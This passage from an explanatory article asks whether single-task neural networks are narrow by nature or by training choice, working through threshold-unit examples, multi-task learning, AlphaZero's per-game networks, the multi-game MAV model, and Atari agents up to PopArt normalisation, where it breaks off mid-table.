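# Are single-task neural networks narrow by nature or by choice of training?

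## What it means for a neural network to be narrow

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set by working through examples. Neural networks recognise speech, translate text and play board games, and many of the best-known ones do a single job. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had a separate network for each board game it mastered, and its chess network cannot play Go. People call such systems "narrow". The word often also implies that neural networks are narrow by nature, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

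### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of *units*. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum to get one output number. Under the simplest rule, the unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The units are arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data as numbers, an output layer delivers the result, and *hidden layers* sit in between. "Deep" learning uses networks with many hidden layers.

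A network's *architecture* consists of its layers, their sizes and their connections. Designers choose the architecture before training, which then sets the weights and thresholds. A network's *interface* is the form of input it accepts and the form of output it can give. A chess network, for example, might take a coded board position as input and give a chess move as output.

Training usually starts from random weights. In the plainest case the designers supply examples, each an input paired with the output they want, and a *loss* or objective function, a formula that turns the gap between actual and desired output into one number. *Gradient descent* lowers that number step by step. For each weight w it works out the slope of the loss L, meaning how fast L rises as w rises, and moves w a little way downhill:

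new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a unit with a single weight that outputs w·x, and let the desired output for x = 2 be 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the squared error drops to 0.64. In a large network the same thing happens to millions or billions of weights at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out all the slopes, layer by layer. (A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so networks trained this way use smoother rules. The jump is handy for examples worked by hand.)

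The data, the loss and the update rule together form the *training procedure*. Nothing in it fixes how many tasks the examples come from.

### Five claims in one word

"This model is narrow" can mean at least five things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The trained weights do one task | The same weights doing a second task |
| The interface admits only one task | A second task posed and answered in the existing input and output format |
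| No weights in this architecture could do several tasks | One set of weights that does them, however anyone found it |
| Ordinary training would not find such weights | A normal training run that finds them |
| The model fails on tasks unlike its training data | Good results on tasks kept out of training |

One of these claims can be true of a network when another is false. A chess network's weights perform one task, and its output layer may have no way to express a Go move, but neither fact determines what the same hidden layers could do with other weights and another output layer. A model trained on hundreds of tasks is not single-task, but it may still fail at an unfamiliar one. François Chollet's objection that many skills do not add up to generality is about that kind of failure.

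The strongest of the five claims is that no setting of the weights would work, since if that is true, no training can succeed. A failed training run does not prove this claim, because the run may have been too short, the data too limited or the loss badly chosen.

### One unit, two tasks

A single threshold unit is small enough to show most of this exactly. Suppose it has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Three possible tasks are AND (fire if both inputs are 1), OR (fire if at least one is) and XOR (fire if exactly one is).

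| x1 | x2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the unit has a third input, t, and fires when x1 + x2 + t is at least 2. With t = 0, both x1 and x2 have to be 1, so the unit computes AND. With t = 1, one of them is enough, so the unit computes OR. The same weights do both tasks, and t determines which one the unit does.

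Without t, the unit cannot compute both AND and OR. On the input (1, 0), AND requires the output 0 and OR requires the output 1, but a function has only one output for each input. Better training or more hidden layers would not help, because the limit is in the interface. Restoring t would remove it, as would giving the network two outputs, one for each task. The two-input unit is not inherently suited to one task over the other, since it computes AND with a threshold of 2 and OR with a threshold of 1, but someone who saw only the version trained on AND might well think it was an AND device by nature.

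A unit can also have too little *capacity* for a task, even when its interface is adequate. Suppose a unit with weights w1, w2 and v and threshold θ should compute AND when t = 0 and XOR when t = 1. At t = 1 it must fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w1 + v ≥ θ and w2 + v ≥ θ. It must not fire for (0, 0) or (1, 1), so v < θ and w1 + w2 + v < θ. Adding the first pair gives w1 + w2 + 2v ≥ 2θ, and adding the second pair gives w1 + w2 + 2v < 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold works, even though the unit receives t as an input.

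Adding a hidden layer lets the network compute AND at t = 0 and XOR at t = 1. One hidden unit is the old unit, unchanged, which fires when x1 + x2 + t ≥ 2. A second hidden unit fires when x1 + x2 + t ≥ 3. The output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off, which happens when the sum is exactly 2.

A single unit cannot compute XOR, even as its only task. It can also be unable to combine two tasks that it could compute separately. One unit can compute NOR, which fires only when both inputs are 0, if its weights are negative. AND needs at least one positive weight. The input t can only shift the threshold, so no single unit can compute AND at t = 0 and NOR at t = 1. Three units can, so enlarging the network removes the conflict between the two tasks over the same weights.

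### From two tasks to any number

The input t worked by turning two functions into one, and the device extends to any list of tasks. If task number i requires the output f_i(x) on the input x, define

F(i, x) = f_i(x).

A list of tasks can be treated as a single function F that takes a task and an input and returns that task's output. A network that computes F does every task on the list. If some tasks have shorter inputs than others, zeros can fill the gap. So any theorem about networks that compute a single function also applies to networks that do a list of tasks.

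The best-known result of this sort is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer and finitely many units stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the range. If each f_i is continuous, the theorem also applies to F, because the tasks sit at separate values of i and a continuous blend can fill the space between them. Some neural networks can therefore represent several tasks at once, though a particular architecture may still be unable to, as the single unit was.

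The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, grants in *Deep Learning* (2018) that, given infinite data, deep learning systems could in principle represent any finite deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs. He adds that whether they can learn the mapping in practice depends on many factors.

The theorem does not cover those factors, the first of which is size. For yes-or-no inputs, a crude construction always works. It gives the network one hidden unit for every input pattern that should produce a 1, and the output fires when any of those units does. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion patterns, so one task might need a billion hidden units, and N tasks N times as many. Useful networks have to be far smaller, which is possible only if the tasks have regularities to exploit.

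The billion-unit network is a lookup table, so someone would have to know every entry before building it, and it gives no useful output for a pattern whose entry is missing. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent, starting from random weights and a limited set of examples, will find them. As Marcus said in an interview with Communications of the ACM, "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

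### No free lunch

A second theorem, David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" result, seems at first to be a problem for any general learner. It concerns learners that see the right outputs for some inputs and have to predict the rest. All learners, including one that guesses at random, have the same accuracy on the unseen inputs when it is averaged over every possible function, with each function counted equally.

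The AND table shows why. Suppose the examples give the output 0 for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two functions fit these examples, AND and the function that is always 0. They disagree about (1, 1), so any prediction there is right for one and wrong for the other. Functions can be paired in the same way for every unseen input in a problem of any size.

No learner, therefore, succeeds without assumptions about which functions are likely. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions *inductive bias*, and Caruana (1997) makes them central to *Multitask Learning*, holding that learning without bias is impossible. The theorem still allows one network to play both chess and Go. It averages performance over all conceivable tasks, nearly all of which are patternless tables that nobody would want computed, and a specialised learner does no better on that average than a general one.

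The usual reply is that real tasks share structure. Edges and textures matter for almost any question about a photograph, and grammar matters in almost any use of text. But some pairs of tasks may not share structure, and only experiments can show which do. The theorem does rule out absolute generality, even for brains. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called brains "extremely general", and that a group of researchers answered that even under ideal conditions the human brain covers only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. Both can be right, since Hassabis may have in mind the problems people meet, while the researchers are counting all possible problems.

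### Locating the limit in the network

The most direct case against the architecture is *The AI Race* (2024), by Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the ISEP engineering school in Paris. Sublime argues that deep networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Sublime's first reason is that the input and output layers have a fixed structure, and changing it means retraining from scratch. The early hidden layers narrow the network further, because layers suited to telling cats from dogs don't suit medical images. The second reason is the objective function, which must have usable slopes and is hard to write down when nobody knows the best answer. The choice of objective function also restricts what the network can be used for.

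The point about fixed interfaces is sound, and the unit without t is a small example of it. But a fixed format is a much weaker restriction than a fixed task. The unit with t also had a fixed format, three numbers in and one out, and did two tasks within it. A format as loose as text allows a great many. Sublime allows that language models are "quite versatile", but treats the division of current systems into game players, image generators and assistants as proof that none is general-purpose. That division is good evidence about the weights their makers trained, but poor evidence about the range of tasks one architecture could perform.

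Sublime also offers a geometrical argument. Let L measure how far a trained system's competence extends beyond its training examples. For a fixed architecture and problem, L tends to zero as examples accumulate, so further training must bring smaller and smaller gains. This argument has some force against runaway self-improvement but gives little support to the claim that neural networks are narrow. Once the examples cover the whole problem, no part of it lies beyond them, so L would be zero even for a system that had mastered everything. The AAAI conference reprinted the article's abstract in 2025 with its title and verdict on neural networks unchanged.

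Marcus's argument is older and rests on a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks with one hidden layer to copy a number from input to output, f(x) = x, with the numbers written in binary. All the training examples were even. The trained networks correctly copied some even numbers outside the training set but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a typical network returned 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate within the region their examples cover and cannot extrapolate beyond it. The 2018 paper treats the weak transfer of later deep learning systems from one situation to another as an extension of the same problem.

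Gradient descent explains that strange result. An even number ends in 0 in binary. Gradient descent changes a weight leading out of an input in proportion to that input's value, so the weights leading from the last digit never moved from their random starting values. The last output unit had the target 0 in every example, so it learned to produce 0. Fifteen is 1111 in binary, and with the last digit forced to 0 it becomes 1110, which is 14.

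Given enough hidden units, a network of this kind has some setting of its weights that copies every digit. The experiment shows that this training procedure, on these examples, did not favour those weights over others that fitted equally well. It is not evidence that the network lacked the capacity to copy. Architecture still matters, because a network that applied one shared rule to every digit position would have copied the last digit correctly after training on the others. Marcus notes that convolution, which reuses the same weights across an image, gives this benefit for objects that shift position, but he argues that the remedy does not extend to other kinds of generalisation. He has since traced the problem to a lack of explicit variables, the equivalent of the x in f(x) = x, which stands for any number.

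This is a serious argument about failure on unfamiliar inputs, but it has much less to do with the number of tasks. A network trained on a thousand tasks could still fail on unfamiliar inputs in each one. The 2018 paper is also milder than its reputation. Marcus doesn't attribute any of the problems to a flaw in the underlying mathematics, and he wants to keep deep learning as one tool among several.

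Marcus has held to this position since. His *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* applied the 1998 argument to large language models (LLMs), citing their failures at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, though newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, and credited the hand-written rules in the software around its language model. In a March survey, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Vaishak Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that AI needs more than scaling and that networks should be combined with symbolic reasoning. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that they could be either a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of machine-checkable mathematics "with no generality whatsoever".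 He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which.

Other researchers reject the remedy of adding hand-crafted symbolic parts. According to Scientific American, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is probably a mistake, and Yann LeCun has called such approaches incompatible with the way networks learn. By contrast, Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale, drawing partly on philosophical arguments such as John Searle's Chinese Room. Even if Bui is right, a network could still do two tasks with one set of weights, which is far less demanding than AGI.

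### Locating the limit in the training

Caruana approached the same question through the training data. Machine-learning researchers in the 1990s normally trained one network per task. Caruana compared this practice with *multi-task learning*, in which one network has an output for each of several tasks and all of them share a hidden layer, as in the two-output solution to the AND/OR problem. In one test, the main task was to steer a simulated vehicle from a strip of 32 pixels showing the road. The multi-task network was also trained to output eight other things, such as the positions of the road's edges and the number of lanes. Its steering error was 0.058, about 16 percent lower than the 0.069 of the best size of single-task network. Both kinds of network received the same images, and the only difference was the extra answers supplied in training.

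To find out whether the content of those answers mattered, Caruana shuffled them at random among the training images, which kept the extra outputs but destroyed their connection with the road. Performance fell back to roughly the single-task level. The gain had therefore come from related information, and meaningless extra tasks did no marked harm in networks of that size.

Caruana's medical example bears most directly on whether narrowness is a choice. The task was to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using only what a doctor knows before admitting them. The database of 14,199 cases also held laboratory results from after admission. These could not serve as inputs because the doctor would not have them when deciding, so a conventional project would have discarded them. Caruana used them as extra outputs, and the network made 5 to 10 percent fewer errors in identifying low-risk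 patients. The people who collected the data did not have multi-task learning in mind. Caruana argues that most problems look like single-task problems because of how researchers were trained, and because someone has usually trimmed the data to fit one task before learning begins.

Within each experiment, the tasks used the same inputs and came from one small domain. A few tasks did slightly worse when trained together, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments show that using one network per task was a convention with drawbacks. They don't show whether tasks as different as captioning a photograph and moving a robot arm can share weights.

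Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks (networks that feed their own earlier activity back in as input), proposed a single network for every task. *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a design named ONE, which receives an extra "goal" input that encodes the current task. This input, which Schmidhuber had used since 1990, is a more elaborate version of t. To add a skill, the method copies ONE and trains the copy on the new task, by trial and error if necessary. Because the copy may lose old skills in the process, the method then trains the original, by ordinary gradient descent, on stored records of the copy performing the new skill and of earlier versions performing the old ones.

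One variant of the method bears on Sublime's claim that a changed network must start again from scratch. It freezes the copy's existing weights, adds a few new units and connections, and trains only those, so the new part can use what the old part already computes. Schmidhuber expects related skills to end up sharing parts of the network, which would make later skills quicker to learn.

ONE is a proposal for how to train a network, and its main requirement is keeping the network's whole history of inputs, actions and rewards, including failed attempts. Schmidhuber concedes that this is not normal practice but considers it feasible, and he would keep only a selection if storage were short.

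## AlphaZero: one algorithm, a separate network for each board game

Schmidhuber wanted a single network for all tasks. Shortly before he proposed this, DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one method but a new network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) gives enough detail to work out which parts of the program were general and which confined each network to its own game.

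### How AlphaZero learns

The network takes a board position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the weights. The list p gives each possible move a probability, and v is a number from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the part of the network that computes p the "policy head" and the part that computes v the "value head". Both heads use the same hidden layers, so even a chess-only network performs two tasks with shared weights, much as Caruana's driving network did.

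AlphaZero picks moves by using the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead from the current position. The search follows one line of play at a time until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and averages v into the score of every move along the line. At each step it favours moves with a high probability, a high average score and few visits so far. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move. The visit counts then give a new list of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes later positions into account.

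AlphaZero plays much better with search than without it. In a chess tournament that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 1777 when the policy head alone chose its moves, and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. (A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91 percent.) The search needs the rules of the game, which the designers supply as ordinary code.

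For training data, the program plays against itself. It starts with random weights, chooses both sides' moves by search and scores the finished game by the rules, with z = 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position then has two targets, the search probabilities π and the final result z. Gradient descent lowers the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The program computes −π·log p by multiplying each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adding the products and reversing the sign. For a given π, this term is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and the constant c sets how strongly the loss penalizes large weights.

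Suppose a position has three legal moves. The search gives them probabilities π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the network gave p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.4. If the player to move goes on to win, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the second is about 0.89. Gradient descent pushes v towards 1 and p towards π. The second term would reach its minimum of about 0.80 if p equalled π. The improved network then guides a better search, and slightly better games replace the oldest ones in the training data, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes.

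The loss contains nothing specific to chess. The game affects training through its rules, which govern the self-play that generates all the data, and through the format of the board position s and the move probabilities p.

### One method, three sets of weights

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go. They adjusted only the random noise that makes the search try unusual moves, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. But they "trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game", starting each from random weights. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, on thousands of specialised chips.

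In 100-game matches, the chess instance won 28 games against the champion program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The shogi instance won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. The Go instance won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

These results are evidence that the architecture can suit more than one game. DeepMind had developed it for Go, whose rules are the same all over the board, which suits a convolutional network because it applies the same weights at every position. Silver and colleagues point out that chess and shogi fit less well. In chess, for instance, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The same architecture still reached superhuman strength in both games. But each game had its own weights, so the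 matches don't show whether one set could have played all three games as well.

### Why a chess network cannot receive a Go position

AlphaZero's input is a stack of *planes*, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In chess, one plane has a 1 wherever the player has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, another does the same for knights, and so on. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it. A few extra planes hold facts such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still legal.

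| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Planes for each of eight positions | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| Extra planes | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Total planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Numbers in the input | 6,137 | 7,616 | 29,322 |
| Moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

The outputs differ just as much. A chess move combines one of 64 starting squares with one of 73 ways to move the piece: 56 combinations of direction and distance, 8 knight's moves and 9 ways for a pawn to promote to something other than a queen. That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 possibilities. A Go move is either a stone placed on one of 361 points or a pass.

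The chess network cannot take a full Go position as input. Its grid has only eight rows, so a stone on the sixteenth row cannot be represented. Cropping the board to one corner would not help much, because no chess plane stands for stones. If someone wrote the stones into the pawn planes, the network would return numbers, but all 4,672 of its moves pick up a piece that is already on the board, so none can place a new stone.

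"The same architecture" therefore cannot include the network's input and output layers. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter in the first layer has 9 × 119 = 1,071 weights for chess and 9 × 17 = 153 for Go.

The designers could have chosen other formats. Silver and colleagues report that training worked with many reasonable encodings, and that a plain list of moves gave almost the same final result in chess and shogi. One network could have received all three games if the designers had padded every board to 19 × 19 and stacked the planes of all the games, 498 in total, with zeros in the planes of the games not in play.

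A network with that larger interface would still not play Go after training only on chess, because its weights would contain nothing about Go. The Go planes would contain zeros in every training example, so the first two terms of the loss would have zero slope with respect to the weights leading out of those planes, as happened with the last digit in Marcus's even-number experiment. The third term would only shrink those weights towards zero.

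### Moving trained weights to another game

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of this test in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 board games in one consistent format. Most AlphaZero-style networks end in fully connected layers, which tie a network to one board size because each unit has its own weight for every input. The researchers used convolutions throughout, so that a network could run on a board of any size. In their tests, the fully convolutional networks generally played better than the ones tied to a single size.

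For each pair of games, the researchers copied the weights trained on one into a network for the other, matching inputs and outputs that had the same meaning, such as "player 1 has a piece here". Without further training, the copy played against a network that had trained on the target game for 20 hours. Copies moved between different games mostly won close to 0 percent of the time. The main exception was the copy moved from Minishogi, a small version of shogi, to shogi itself, which won 97 percent. Within the same game, copies moved from a small board to a larger one also often won more than half their games. Games on small boards are quicker to play, so those networks had usually completed more training in the same 20 hours.

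Chess and Go are an especially poor match for transferring weights. In Ludii's format, a chess move has a starting square and a destination, while a Go move has only a destination, so the weights that select chess moves have almost no counterpart in Go.

The researchers then trained each copy for 20 hours on its new game. Among games won by completing a line, the earlier training generally helped or did no serious harm. But Diagonal Hex and Hex have different rules about which cells connect, and many networks moved from the first to the second still won far fewer than half their games against networks that had started from scratch. Old weights can thus be a worse starting point than random ones, which is an obstacle to reusing a specialist. This does not rule out a shared network, because all these networks learned one game before another, and training on several games at once might find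 different weights.

### Four games in one model

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves, so its search no longer needed the rules as code. The same algorithm also handled Atari video games, but it still trained a new network for each game. A later DeepMind paper, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), borrowed MuZero's idea of searching without a game engine but used one set of weights for several games. Its *multi-action-value model* (MAV) plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex.

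MAV is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It works on sequences of *tokens*, units such as a piece of a word or one square of a board, each coded as a number. It has 2.7 billion weights and uses the architecture of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Schultz and colleagues trained it from random weights, using only games written out as text.

Each training example begins with a header that names the game and lists the inputs and the requested outputs. Like t in the AND/OR unit, the game's name selects which of several functions the same weights compute. Depending on the header, MAV can list the best moves with their values, choose one move, or work out the position that a move leads to. It can therefore replace the game engine during search in chess and Connect Four. The researchers had not trained it enough to do this in Hex, so an engine still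 supplied the legal moves and new positions.

The training targets came from Stockfish for both forms of chess and from existing specialised engines for Connect Four and Hex. The researchers converted each engine's evaluation of a move into a winning chance and sorted the chances into 64 ranges, each with its own token. A model could then predict a move's value in any of the four games by predicting a token.

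In the table below, a simple tree search that plays random games to the end has a rating of 0. Each game has its own scale, so ratings can be compared only within a game.

| Game | Training positions | MAV alone | MAV with search (simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1 billion | 1317 | 1707 (2,000) |
| Chess960 | 1.2 billion | 1213 | 1602 (2,000) |
| Connect Four | 21.8 million | 98 | 499 (1,000) |
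| Hex | 125.6 million | 713 | 1048 (500) |

A scoring method that averages over the 64 ranges raises MAV's chess rating without search to 1367. Schultz and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to 2923 on an established scale for chess engines, and that MAV reaches 3209 with 2,000 simulations per move, compared with 3474 for Stockfish at its highest level. The figure with search overstates MAV's strength, because the scale is for fast games and 2,000 simulations took about 12 minutes.

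MAV did more than look up stored answers. Only 10 percent of the chess positions in its test games had appeared in training, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had. On randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play, it chose a legal move 99.6 percent of the time.

MAV learned four games and still played chess about as well as a chess-only transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. In the MAV tournament, MAV rated 1367 and the chess-only transformer 1370. The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether learning other games interferes with chess, because MAV has ten times as many weights and trained on more positions. A larger network may have room for extra games that a smaller one would lack.

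The model is weakest at Connect Four, where its lead of 98 points over the simple search means an expected score of only about 64 percent. Schultz and colleagues suspect that differences in the games' complexity explain such gaps. The data may matter too, because chess and Chess960 make up about 97 percent of the training positions and Connect Four only half a percent. Interference from the other games is another possible cause. Training a model of the same size on the Connect Four data alone would help separate these explanations.

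MAV is narrow because it was trained only on games. It uses the same architecture and token system as ordinary language models, so it can receive a question in English, but it cannot hold a conversation. It lacks only the weights for conversation, whereas the chess instance of AlphaZero lacked both weights suited to Go and a way to receive a Go position. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding language data, perhaps in a larger model, though they had not yet done so.

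MAV's success at four games also doesn't imply skill at a fifth. A prompt could name draughts in its header and describe the board, but MAV would have seen no training example linking that name to the rules or to good moves. The published ratings cover only games that MAV had trained on. Two of them are forms of chess, and all four are two-player games in which both sides see the whole board. The method also relied on strong engines to evaluate billions of positions, and many tasks outside board games have no comparable source of answers.

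## Atari: from one network per game to one network for 57 games

A video game computes a score, which can replace the engines that supplied MAV's training targets. Researchers have used such scores to train networks on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. These games also mostly avoid the interface problem that kept AlphaZero's chess network from accepting a Go position, because they all use the same screen and joystick. A network built for one game can therefore at least accept input from another.

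### DQN: one design, 49 sets of weights

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented DeepMind's *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. DQN's reward is the change in the score.

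DQN's input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. It has one output for each action, and that output, Q(s, a), estimates the *return* from taking action a in situation s. The return G is the sum of future rewards, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ, here 0.99:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose action a brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then r plus γ times the highest Q-value in s′, and gradient descent lowers the squared gap between the two:

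(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

If Q(s, a) is 3, the reward is 1 and the best Q-value in s′ is 4, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, so training pushes Q(s, a) up from 3.

Two techniques keep this process stable. The program stores its last million frames and learns from random samples of them, because successive frames are too alike. It also computes the targets with an older copy of the network, so they don't shift at every update. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance got much worse when the team stopped using the stored frames.

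Nothing in DQN's loss refers to a particular game. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five games and then kept them for all 49. The networks' designs differed only in the number of outputs, which ranged from 4 to 18 to match the number of actions each game allows. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Like AlphaZero, DQN was therefore a general method that produced specialised weights.

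Raw scores cannot be averaged across games, because some games pay out thousands of points and others a handful. Mnih and colleagues used a *human-normalised score*:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The scale sets random play at 0 percent and the human tester, a professional with about two hours of practice at each game, at 100. In Breakout, for example, random play scores about 2 points and a human about 30, so an agent with 16 points gets 50 percent. DQN exceeded 75 percent in 29 of the 49 games.

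### One network for 57 games

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. Their system, IMPALA, also from DeepMind, runs many copies of its agent in parallel and sends their experience to a central learner, which updates the weights. They assigned a fixed number of copies to each game. The network had 15 convolutional layers and fewer than two million weights, and it learned from 200 million frames of each game, or 11.4 billion in total.

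The network received no label for the game it was playing, like the t in the AND/OR example. It rarely needed one because the picture was usually enough to identify the game. A frame of Pong looks nothing like a frame of Seaquest, a submarine game.

*IMPALA* reports a median score across the 57 games of 59.7 percent for the shared network and 191.8 percent for networks of the same design that were each trained on one game. Tuning is unlikely to explain this gap, because a search adjusted the shared network's settings during training, while the single-game networks had fixed settings.

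Sharing weights worked better in DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D environments. Espeholt and colleagues also trained one network on 30 tasks there, and it averaged 46.5 percent against 44.5 percent for separate specialists, with each task capped at 100 percent. With automatic tuning, the shared network reached 49.4 percent. Its clearest gains were on tasks with language instructions and on laser tag. All the DeepMind Lab tasks use a first-person camera and the same physics, whereas Atari games differ in both appearance and rules. As in Caruana's experiments, related tasks seem to help one another more, but unrelatedness was only part of the problem on Atari.

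### Why high-scoring games dominate

DQN and IMPALA both *clipped* rewards during training on Atari, so any reward above 1 counted as 1 and any below −1 counted as −1. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained IMPALA on the games' real points, without clipping. Its median score fell from 59.7 to 0.3 percent, and it learned nothing on at least half of the games.

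IMPALA's update rule explains the drop. Like AlphaZero's network, IMPALA's gives each action a probability, π(a|s), and estimates a value, v(s), which in this case is the expected return. After the agent takes action a and observes a return G, the weights change in proportion to

(G − v)·∇v for the value, and

(G − v)·∇log π(a|s) for the policy.

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the weights. The policy update makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected and less likely if it led to a lower one.

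Both updates contain the factor G − v, the error in the estimate. Suppose v is near 0 early in training, and one game gives a return of 20,000 and another a return of 20. The errors are then about as large as the returns. If the slopes are similar in size, the high-scoring game changes the shared weights about a thousand times as much as the low-scoring one, so training fits the shared layers almost entirely to the high-scoring game. A lower learning rate would not help, because it shrinks both updates by the same factor. The imbalance also persists as the estimates improve, since an error of 10 percent is still 2,000 points in one game and 2 in the other.

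Clipping rewards reduces the problem but changes what the agent learns to maximise. If a game has only positive rewards, an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores and ignores how much, so a 10-point target is worth as much as a 200-point one. The scale of returns also still differs widely between games, because it depends on how frequent the rewards are. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100, while a reward of 1 at every hundredth step gives an average return of only 1. The designers could not fix the right scale for each game in advance, because returns rise as the agent gets better.

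### How PopArt balances the games

Hessel and colleagues adapted PopArt, a normalisation method that dates from 2016, to this problem. They gave the network a separate value output for each game, and for each game i they kept running estimates of the average return, μᵢ, and the average squared return, νᵢ:

μᵢ ← (1 − β)μᵢ + βG

νᵢ ← (1 − β)νᵢ + βG²

σᵢ = √(νᵢ − μᵢ²)

The constant β was 0.0003, so these averages changed slowly. The standard deviation σᵢ measures how widely the returns for game i vary around their mean.

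Each value output now produces a normalised estimate, nᵢ = wᵢf + bᵢ, where f is the output of the last hidden layer. (In practice f is a list of numbers and wᵢ a list of weights, but the algebra is the same.) The estimate in real points is vᵢ = σᵢnᵢ + μᵢ. In both updates, the factor G − v becomes

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ.

Suppose returns have a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000 in the high-scoring game, and a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 in the low-scoring game. A return of 20,000 in the first and a return of 20 in the second are both normalized to 1, so they now influence the shared weights about equally.

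Normalising in this way creates a new difficulty. Whenever μ or σ changes, the same normalised output stands for a different number of points, so an estimate that was correct a moment ago becomes wrong. PopArt therefore changes w and b at the same time, so that the estimate in real points stays the same for every f:

σ′(w′f + b′) + μ′ = σ(wf + b) + μ

For this to hold at every f, the terms that multiply f must match, so σ′w′ = σw. The remaining terms must match too, so σ′b′ + μ′ = σb + μ. Solving for the new weight and the new constant gives

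w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

For example, let w = 2, b = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the estimate is 2f + 1. If the mean becomes 5 and the standard deviation 10, then w′ = 0.2 and b′ = (1 + 0 − 5)/10 = −0.4. The new estimate is 10(0.2f − 0.4) + 5 = 2f + 1, as before.

| Agent on 57 Atari games | Networks | Median, clipped rewards | Median, real points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA specialists | 57 | 191.8% | – |
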